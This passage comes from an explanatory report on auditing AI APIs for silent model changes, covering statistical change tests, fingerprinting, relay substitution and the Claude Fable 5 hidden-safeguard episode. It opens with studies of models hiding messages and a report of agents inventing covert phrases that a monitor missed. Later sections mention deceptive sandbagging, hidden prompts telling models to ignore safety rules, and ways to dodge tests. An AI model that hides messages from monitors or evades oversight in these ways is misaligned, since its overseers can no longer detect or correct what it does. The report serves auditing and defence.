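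Those two models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better. Ability also varies widely between models of the same generation. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a message and a rule for hiding it, and collected 7,200 responses. In 706 of them, the researchers could reconstruct the message from patterns that the instructions had not spelled out, and 675 of those came from Gemini-3.5-Flash. In 168 responses, the message was recoverable but the receiving model failed to read it. An evaluation that counts only successful deliveries would have recorded those 168 as failures to hide anything, underestimating the sender's ability.

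In these experiments the researchers asked for the hidden message, but another experiment may have gone further. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора — и обманули систему слежения* that two models in an Oxford laboratory agreed on their own harmless-looking phrases for counting cards at blackjack, and that a detector flagged nothing.

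## Testing from outputs whether a model has changed

Watermark tests detect particular patterns, but a reviewer who suspects a silent update rarely knows what has changed and so needs a more general tool, the two-sample test. This test compares answers collected before a given date with answers collected after it, to check whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The reviewer has to collect the first set before the update, because a provider that replaces a model often stops serving the old one.

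### How many answers a test needs

In the simplest case, the reviewer sends one prompt many times and counts how often one particular answer comes back. Let $d$ be the difference between the answer's frequency before and after the update, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the two frequencies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at a 5% risk of false alarm, the reviewer needs roughly this many answers from each version:

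$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An unchanged model produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, and the extra 0.84 ensures that a real change exceeds that threshold in 80% of tests.

The reviewer needs about 39,000 answers from each version to detect a change in the frequency from 50% to 51%, but only about 390 to detect a change from 50% to 60%. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a change one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many answers.

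It also assumes that the reviewer decided beforehand which answer to watch. A reviewer who watches 20 unrelated answers, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Running one such test every hour produces about 440 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which again raises the number of answers required.

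### What benchmark scores miss

Many reviewers check whether a model has changed by comparing its benchmark scores before and after an update. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. After an update, it gets 60 of those wrong but gets 60 others right. The score is still 80%, although 120 answers have flipped. A developer whose product depends on one of the 60 lost answers has a problem that the score does not show.

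Comparing two versions' answers question by question can show whether a model has changed. If two runs of the old version disagree on 20 questions by chance, 120 disagreements between the old version and the new one are strong evidence of a change. The opinion survey that detected a change in GPT-3.5 in 2023 used this method.

Marking answers only as right or wrong still discards information. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) describe two versions of a Llama model that both scored below 10% on a programming benchmark. One wrote code that didn't work, and the other wrote nonsense with rows of exclamation marks. They also note that benchmark testers typically use temperature zero, which would hide an update like the one that made "Tuesday" slightly less likely.

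Running benchmarks continuously is also expensive. A project called DailyBench spent $5 a day testing five models four times a day, and Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, compares the full text of answers without requiring the tester to know which ones are correct. The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from two sources. These can be the same endpoint at two times or, if the model's weights are public, an endpoint and a copy that the tester runs.

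The test measures how far apart the two sets are with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It rests on a simple idea: if both sets come from the same distribution, an answer should resemble answers from the other set as much as it resembles answers from its own. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two answers from the first source to the same prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ two answers from the second. Then

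$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pairs, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple $k$ that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

With one-word answers, $k$ is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. Suppose a model used to answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and now always answers "yes". Two old answers match half the time, two new ones always match, and an old and a new one match half the time. The discrepancy is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.5. If the model had not changed, the discrepancy would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.

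The discrepancy between two real samples is never exactly zero, even if the model hasn't changed, so the tester needs to know how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce. One way to find out is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, as in the fruit test for watermarks, and count how often the shuffled sets give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five models, comparing the originals with quantized and watermarked versions. They used 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with ten 50-token answers to each. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. Its power was much lower for telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

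It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This helps a reviewer who does not know what an update was about, because training on one subject tends to change a model's answers on others.

Commercial services usually return text rather than tokens, so the test has to compare characters, which weakens it. When comparing characters, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-positive rate.

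In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper says that the company did not see the results before publication.)

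The results depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming and chat prompts. Perplexity failed every test, and the outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's outputs were less varied, which a lower temperature could have caused, rather than that they came from a different model.

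### One answer per prompt

A tester who has a copy of the model can make do with a single answer to each prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proceed as follows:

1. They send a prompt to the endpoint once and to their own copy 100 times.
2. They use their copy to score all 101 answers. At each step the copy ranks every possible token from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
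3. They find where the endpoint's answer falls among the other 100, as a position between 0 and 1.
4. They repeat this for 100 prompts.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. If it picks improbable tokens more often than it should, the positions bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

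$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_i$ is the $i$-th smallest position. Perfectly even positions make the sum zero.

Zhu and colleagues simulated dishonest providers that sent some requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. The rate was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three small models and 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with rates of 86% to 90%.

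The test is less sensitive than Model Equality Testing to trivial differences in formatting. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged this service every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

Another advantage is that the prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider would struggle to tell the test from ordinary traffic. But the method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude or GPT.

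### Tracking logprobs

When a provider returns logprobs, a reviewer can read the probabilities directly and avoid most of the sampling problem. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

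Here $m$ is the number of different tokens that appear in the readings, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ before and after. If a token is missing from a reading, the test gives it the lowest logprob in that reading. In the meeting-day example, the logprobs of "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Friday" moved by 0.030, 0.070 and 0.020, so $S$ is 0.04.

The test then shuffles the readings between the two groups, and its p-value is the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as the observed value. With ten readings in each group, there are 184,756 ways to divide them. If the real division gives the largest $S$, only that division and the same one with the groups swapped reach it. The p-value is then 2/184,756, or about 0.00001, so twenty one-token requests can provide very strong evidence.

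Chauvin and colleagues measured the method's sensitivity with a benchmark they built, called TinyChange. It contains 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made the alterations in four ways, from barely any change to a drastic one:

- ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, for 1 to 512 steps of one example each
- LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones
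- pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero
- adding random noise to every weight

The fine-tuning examples were real conversations with GPT-4. The researchers chose them because they resembled what the models already wrote, which made the change harder to detect.

Three methods were compared by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

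| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions, compared one by one | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so there is only modest evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. Their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Each yearly figure is the cost of taking one reading per hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, it takes 20 hours to collect ten readings before a change and ten after it.

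Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect with every method. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this is because LoRA changes the weights less per step. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step. But they used the same very low learning rate, which controls the size of each step, for both kinds of training. Zhu and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for LoRA, and their rank test detected the change within one pass through 500 examples. LoRA updates in practice may therefore be easier to detect than TinyChange suggests.

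TinyChange contains no quantized models, although quantization is one of the changes that customers most suspect. Random noise resembles rounding error and is probably a fair substitute, but the benchmark doesn't directly measure how well these methods detect an 8-bit version.

The test's main drawback is that it needs logprobs, which fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter returned. Providers can also change the conditions the test relies on. Within a single hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The test still works with longer outputs but costs more.

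### Prompts with two tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only text. A border input is a prompt for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are tied, or close enough that rounding noise decides between them, and a tiny update can break the tie.

The effect depends on temperature. If one token's score is ahead of another's by a gap $g$, and no other token matters, softmax gives the leading token a probability of

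$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.1. The sample-size formula gives the number of answers that a reviewer needs from each version:

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | One token ahead by 1 before the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,300 | 8,200 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 590,000 |
| 0.01 | 12 | about 10⁴⁴ |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are about equally useful. At temperature 0.01, a tester can detect the update from about a dozen answers to the tied prompt, while the other prompt is useless because the model almost always gives the same reply.

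Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds for language models in general. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can do. With only two tokens and a small change $\delta$ in the gap, the ratio reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2\,p\,(1-p)}{T^2}$$

For a prompt whose top two tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter as the temperature $T$ falls, so the ratio grows without limit. For any other prompt, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

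Exact ties between two tokens' scores happen because computers store scores with limited precision. If scores could take any value, ties would almost never occur. The numerical noise that complicates logprob tracking helps here, because it makes a tied model switch between the two tokens even at temperature zero. If providers adopted arithmetic that gives the same result every time, the switching would stop, and testers would have to use a temperature slightly above zero.

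To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers has a 75% chance of being kept. Finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the endpoints.

Suppose a border input makes a model begin its reply with "Sure" half the time and "Yes" the other half. After an update, ten replies in a row begin with "Sure". If the model had not changed, the chance of all ten replies beginning with the same word would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

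Chauvin and colleagues send only three requests per prompt every hour, because ten would still add up to a large number. With one prompt this would be unreliable, since an unchanged model gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. They therefore use five prompts, which reduces the chance that an unchanged model gives three identical replies to every prompt to about 0.1%. The test itself measures how far the mix of replies to each prompt has shifted and averages the results.

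On an extended TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

The method does not work everywhere. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the tester could not see the first token it produced. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin also reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, and the reason is still unknown. Hard-coded rules for temperature zero may be involved, but he does not think they explain the difference.

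### How often deployed models change

Because both methods are so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run them on commercial services for long periods. They tracked logprobs every hour on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between companies:

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Changes | Combined years of tracking | Endpoints |
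| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Four others | 0.7 | 3 | 4.6 | 17 |

Luck alone probably doesn't explain why no changes were seen in OpenAI's endpoints. At the average rate, they would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3% if the changes were independent. OpenAI gives its versions dated names, which may make it less likely to alter a version after release.

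These figures count only large changes. To limit false alarms, the researchers reported a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the tracked tokens had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would have missed the Tuesday update, which had an $S$ of 0.04, and many of the small alterations in TinyChange. The method can detect a single training step in a laboratory, but the field study was not set up to detect one.

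B3IT found a higher rate, about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, based on changes at 8 of 53 monitored endpoints over 23 days. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since this study covered inexpensive endpoints, used a different threshold and lasted less than a month. One change matches the Mistral replacement that Together AI had announced in its changelog. Two others affected the same DeepSeek model at different companies and may have been a similar replacement.

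Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of the providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes in the logprob study, 34 affected models with public weights. Publishing a model's weights does not commit every company that hosts it to running them unaltered, though customers might expect these models to be the most stable.

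### Identifying the model that answers

A two-sample test can show that two sets of answers differ, but it doesn't identify the model behind either. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tries to identify models from their answers to prompts such as "Name a poet. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few popular answers, but each also has distinctive answers that it tends to repeat. For example, one model may keep answering "petrichor" to a different prompt that most models answer with "lavender".

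Parikh asked 94 models 96 such questions, eight times each, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method looks up how often each candidate gave the same answers, adds up the logarithms of those frequencies, and picks the candidate with the highest total. A small correction keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a candidate. The method identified the right model from 40 one-word answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

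Parikh then tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints advertised as serving 13 open models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 endpoints matched their advertised model. The clearest exception was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4, and in two of three attempts its output identified it as Gemma 4. Models also split text into tokens differently, and the endpoint billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Those counts match Gemma 4's, whereas Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

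Another exception, Kimi K2.5, was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off. The last two remain unexplained.

This method suits a different purpose from logprob tracking. It can detect that a provider has substituted another model, but it is deliberately coarse, so a lightly fine-tuned model should still match its original. A separate comparison in the same study found that 22 endpoints differed from other providers' versions of the same model, yet 18 of them still matched the model they were advertised as. The method can also choose only among models in its reference set, so it would match a new model to its closest relative there.

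*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines relay services, which resell access to other companies' models and can profit by substituting cheaper ones. An auditor asks the relay five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. Each audit costs $0.003 to $0.048.

Each question yields a p-value, and the test combines the five so that uninformative questions don't hide a strong result from another. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. Across 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, the evidence of a substitution was clearly stronger than when the service ran the model it claimed, even for models from the same family.

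The stored answers can also reveal partial substitution. In simulations where a relay sent half its requests to a cheaper model, estimates of that share were typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by less than two with 500. The simulated relay chose which requests to divert at random, but a real one could choose them strategically.

Quantizing a model is much harder to detect from its text than replacing it with another model. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, trained models to recognise text from quantized versions of themselves. When a model saw answers from its 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions side by side, it identified the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time, but the 8-bit and 16-bit answers less than half the time. When it saw only one answer, it identified the precision about 38% of the time, compared with 33%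 for guessing. The models' activations revealed the precision almost perfectly, so the 8-bit version does differ from the original, but very little of that difference appears in the text.

The experiment asked models to judge individual answers, which is harder than comparing hundreds at once. But Gao and Zhu's statistical tests also had difficulty detecting 8-bit models at the sample sizes they used. A customer who sees only text is therefore unlikely to notice when a careful provider reduces a 16-bit model to 8 bits, unless a far more sensitive method such as B3IT proves able to detect quantization.

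### What an alarm means

None of the two-sample tests reveals the cause of a difference. New weights, a different chip or an added sentence in the system prompt can each produce a positive result.

Miao and colleagues measured how often a test rejects a model when only its settings have changed. They tried 26 harmless changes. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case, the test rejected it in at least 99 of 100 audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. Parikh cites a study in which adding a system prompt made Model Equality Testing reject honest providers 67% of the time and made the rank test reject them 53% of the time.

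Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. If a customer wants to know whether the provider has swapped the weights, the alarm is misleading. If a regulator wants to know whether last month's safety test still applies, an added system prompt is a real change, and the alarm is correct.

The size of a difference does not reliably indicate its importance, either. An instruction to write in lower case harmlessly changes nearly every answer, while a slightly greater willingness to help with something dangerous might barely change the statistics. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking as a cheap first alarm that triggers a more thorough investigation. This makes sense as long as somebody has time to investigate. A reviewer watching 189 endpoints that each change 0.86 times a year on average should expect about three alarms a week.

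Billing records can sometimes narrow down the cause, because providers usually charge for every token the model reads, including any hidden text they add. When Parikh asked several models for the date, the bill showed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7, most of which must be standing instructions that the customer never sees. A bill with no extra tokens proves little, though, because five models with such bills gave the correct date. Parikh had not supplied it, so it must have reached them in some way that was not charged for.

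A provider that wants to avoid detection could recognise test prompts and send them to the original model. The cheapest tests are the easiest to recognise, because ordinary customers rarely send the letter "x" every hour and request a single token. B3IT uses different prompts for each endpoint, so a provider cannot look them up in advance, but its very short requests at temperature zero are still unusual. Parikh's proposal to keep some questions secret and rotate them is untested. Zhu and colleagues' realistic prompts are the hardest to recognise, but their test needs a copy of the model.

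Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that treated test prompts differently would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt it more than an undisclosed update would. These risks may deter an established company, but they are less likely to deter an anonymous relay service that can reopen under another name.

Even with an honest provider, a test covers only the requests the tester sends. When Anthropic's faulty routing affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a monitor that sent 20 requests would have had an 85% chance of encountering no affected ones.

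## Changes that appear only on some requests

Outside reviewers are worst placed when a change affects only rare requests. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent requests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

In June 2026 Anthropic expected a hidden restriction on its model Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a reviewer who sends 1,000 prompts has a 74% chance that none are affected, and needs to send about 10,000 for a 95% chance that at least one is.

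| Share of requests affected | Chance that 1,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts for a 95% chance of one sighting | Affected requests per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.004% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 74% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The third column is roughly 3 divided by $p$. By the same rule, a reviewer who finds no change in 1,000 prompts can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A provider with a million requests a day could still have nearly 3,000 affected ones.

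The formula holds only if the reviewer's prompts are a random sample of real traffic, which they seldom are. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and nobody else triggered the restriction, it would affect 30% of their requests. A reviewer working at one of them would have a 97% chance of encountering it within ten requests. A reviewer elsewhere could send a million prompts on unrelated topics without encountering it.

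A reviewer who guesses which topic triggers a rare behaviour can make it appear often. But the trigger could instead be a date, a customer's name or a secret phrase, and the reviewer may then have nothing to base a guess on.

### Encountering a change without recognising it

The Thai characters that appeared in some of Claude's English answers in 2025 were obvious to anyone who got them. A slightly worse answer to a hard question is harder to recognize as a sign of a change, because models give such answers even when nothing has changed.

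Suppose a model normally completes 80% of difficult tasks on one topic, and a hidden intervention cuts this to 60%. Half of the failures on affected requests would have happened anyway, and a failed answer doesn't show whether the intervention caused it. A reviewer could still detect the drop by comparing answers to affected requests with and without the intervention. About 80 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But the reviewer would need to know the topic and have access to a version without the intervention.

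Without that knowledge, the comparison is impractical. If the intervention affects 0.03% of ordinary requests, it lowers the overall success rate by 0.006 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take about 700 million answers from each version, according to the sample-size formula for two-sample tests.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was then restricted to vetted partners, but adds protections against misuse. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt at distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

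A fourth set of safeguards covered the development of frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original. These safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "will not be visible to the user". Fable would not hand the request to another model. It would answer less effectively, through methods such as these:

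- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user doesn't see.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the software adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, of which LoRA is one version, produces a small set of extra weights that the software can apply to some requests and not others.

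Anthropic gave these as examples and did not specify which it used. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic and expected them to have little effect on the model's behaviour apart from limiting its help with frontier development. It said it was concerned that Fable would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to restrict the companies most willing to break those terms.

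Anthropic's launch announcement listed only the three visible categories, and people learned of the fourth by reading the card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash over the card's paragraph about it began within hours of the release.

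Two press accounts instead describe a silent switch to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* suggests that researchers noticed Fable rerouting their requests, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, attributes the discovery to the card. The original wording ruled out such a switch, and a few hours would have left little time for the testing needed to establish one. The limits therefore more likely came to light through disclosure than through testing.

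Anthropic withdrew the policy so quickly that no one knows whether testers would eventually have found the silent safeguards. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed. One thought China would need only a few hours of studying the model's answers to work out the pattern. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research might not easily recognise the degraded version.

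The second commenter has the stronger argument, at least for a single account with no reference version. A well-funded competitor could disguise the same programming problem as, say, a weather simulation, and check whether the model did better when the request did not mention language models. But a difference would be ambiguous, since a model may be better at one kind of task. The competitor would also have to guess which wording the detection software would miss.

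### The argument over silence

The researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened. The intervention affected 0.03% of traffic, but anyone who works near the restricted topic has to wonder whether it caused each disappointing answer. An evaluator who measured Fable's skill at AI research could have published a low score without knowing that the safeguard had caused it.

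Anthropic's defence was that invisible safeguards can be narrower. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible ones could ship quickly "with very few false positives", meaning harmless requests that the software flags by mistake.

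The case for hiding a safeguard from users is sound but limited. Some automated attacks send a model thousands of slightly different prompts and keep the ones that get past its safeguards. If users see a notice whenever a safeguard is applied, the attacker learns after each attempt whether it worked. To stay ahead, the provider has to block requests that merely resemble forbidden ones, including some harmless ones. If the only sign of the safeguard is a somewhat worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt.

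However, silence removes a way to correct mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users' complaints about false positives had helped Anthropic make earlier safeguards more precise. People cannot complain about a restriction they don't know they have triggered. Outsiders therefore had only Anthropic's word that false positives were few, and could not have told if the restriction later grew to cover more topics. The same post asks why, if silence works better against attackers, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity and biology, where the danger seems greater.

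Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. From then on, its apps would visibly send flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, and its API would refuse them and give a reason. The restriction remained, and Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the safeguards.

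One commenter on the same post soon encountered the visible version, when Fable passed his work on the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint to Opus 4.8. He wrote that the quality was high and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how people can miss a substitution when the result looks good.

Even visible switches between models made evaluation awkward. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when it included Opus 4.8's answers, and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 had supplied correct answers to nearly 38% of the questions. If Anthropic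 had made those substitutions silently, Vals AI would have credited Fable with the full 93%.

### Changing the weights or intervening on requests

A provider can train a conditional behaviour into a model's weights, so that the model itself responds to the condition. It can also use separate software to pick out certain requests and treat them differently, as Anthropic did with Fable.

Training is hard to confine to one condition because a model uses many of the same weights for everything. The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a developer wants to raise the score of a trigger input $t$ by an amount $\Delta$, and makes the smallest change to the weights that does this. The score of any other input $x$ then changes by

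$$\Delta_x = \Delta\,\frac{t\cdot x}{t\cdot t}$$

Here $t\cdot x$ means multiplying the two inputs number by number and adding up the results, which measures how much they overlap. If the overlap is 1% of $t\cdot t$, raising the trigger's score by 5 also raises the other input's score by 0.05. A shift of that size made "Tuesday" measurably less likely in the meeting-day example.

Change tests have detected fine-tuning in language models even from prompts on unrelated subjects, although these models are not weighted sums. The fine-tuning used ordinary training examples, not hidden triggers, so it is an inference that a change test would also tend to detect a trigger trained into the weights. Even if it did, a small shift in the probability of a word such as "Tuesday" would give no clue to the secret phrase or to how the model responds to it.

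A careful developer could weaken this side effect. In the weighted-sum case, the developer can choose a weight change that has no overlap with any input on a list of known tests, so the scores on those inputs stay exactly the same. If the model has billions of weights, the list can be long. Scores on other inputs could still shift, so reviewers have a reason to keep some of their test prompts secret.

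Intervening only on selected requests leaves the probabilities of the answers to all other requests unchanged, because the software sends those requests through the same weights with the same instructions and sampling rule. A change test that sends the letter "x" every hour would find no change, however sensitive it was, unless the software flagged that letter. This follows from how the intervention works and does not depend on any measurement of Fable. An intervention might leave other traces, such as a delay or extra tokens on the bill, but a provider could remove many of them.

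Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues on similar grounds that undeclared interventions of this kind would be far easier to hide than undeclared changes to what a company trains its model to do. A provider could introduce and withdraw them quickly, and could limit them to one demographic group, political party or person. Forethought offers no measurements, but its argument about targeting is consistent with the arithmetic, since reviewers outside the targeted group would have nothing to observe.

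The Fable case also shows that a company's training goals do not fully determine how its product behaves. Under Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out the values it trains Claude to have, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It should not sandbag deceptively (underperform on purpose while appearing to try). The model's weights could have met that standard perfectly while the software around them worked against it. Safety tests can also miss the effects of this software. Anthropic ran most of its alignment assessment on Mythos 5 without Fable's added safeguards, and added a smaller set of tests with its production misuse classifiers switched on.

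For someone inside the company, though, a rule that selects requests is easier to find than a trigger trained into the weights. The rule has to exist somewhere in the serving software, and an engineer with access can read it there or look up the affected requests in the logs. Nobody can find the trigger by reading a file of several hundred billion numbers. A regulator who obtained only the weights would not see a prompt change or a steering vector that the provider stored separately.

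### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers have reason to care about rare behaviour even when they don't suspect that anyone caused it deliberately. A model may pass a test of a thousand prompts and then do something dangerous when it gets a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures.

The formula $(1-p)^n$ uses one average rate for all prompts, but some prompts are much likelier than others to bring out a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues call the chance that an answer to a particular prompt shows the behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt that a model refuses 99 times in 100 looks harmless in a test with one answer each, but its elicitation probability is 1%. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad answer across $n$ prompts is

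$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Nobody can measure every $p_i$ in advance, so the method estimates the most dangerous ones:

1. The developer draws a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the kind expected after release.
2. For each prompt, the developer estimates the elicitation probability, either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's logprobs.
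3. The developer takes the ten highest values and fits a curve to show how the probability rises as prompts get rarer.
4. The developer extends the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

The curve has the form

$$-\ln Q(n) = K\,n^{-s}$$

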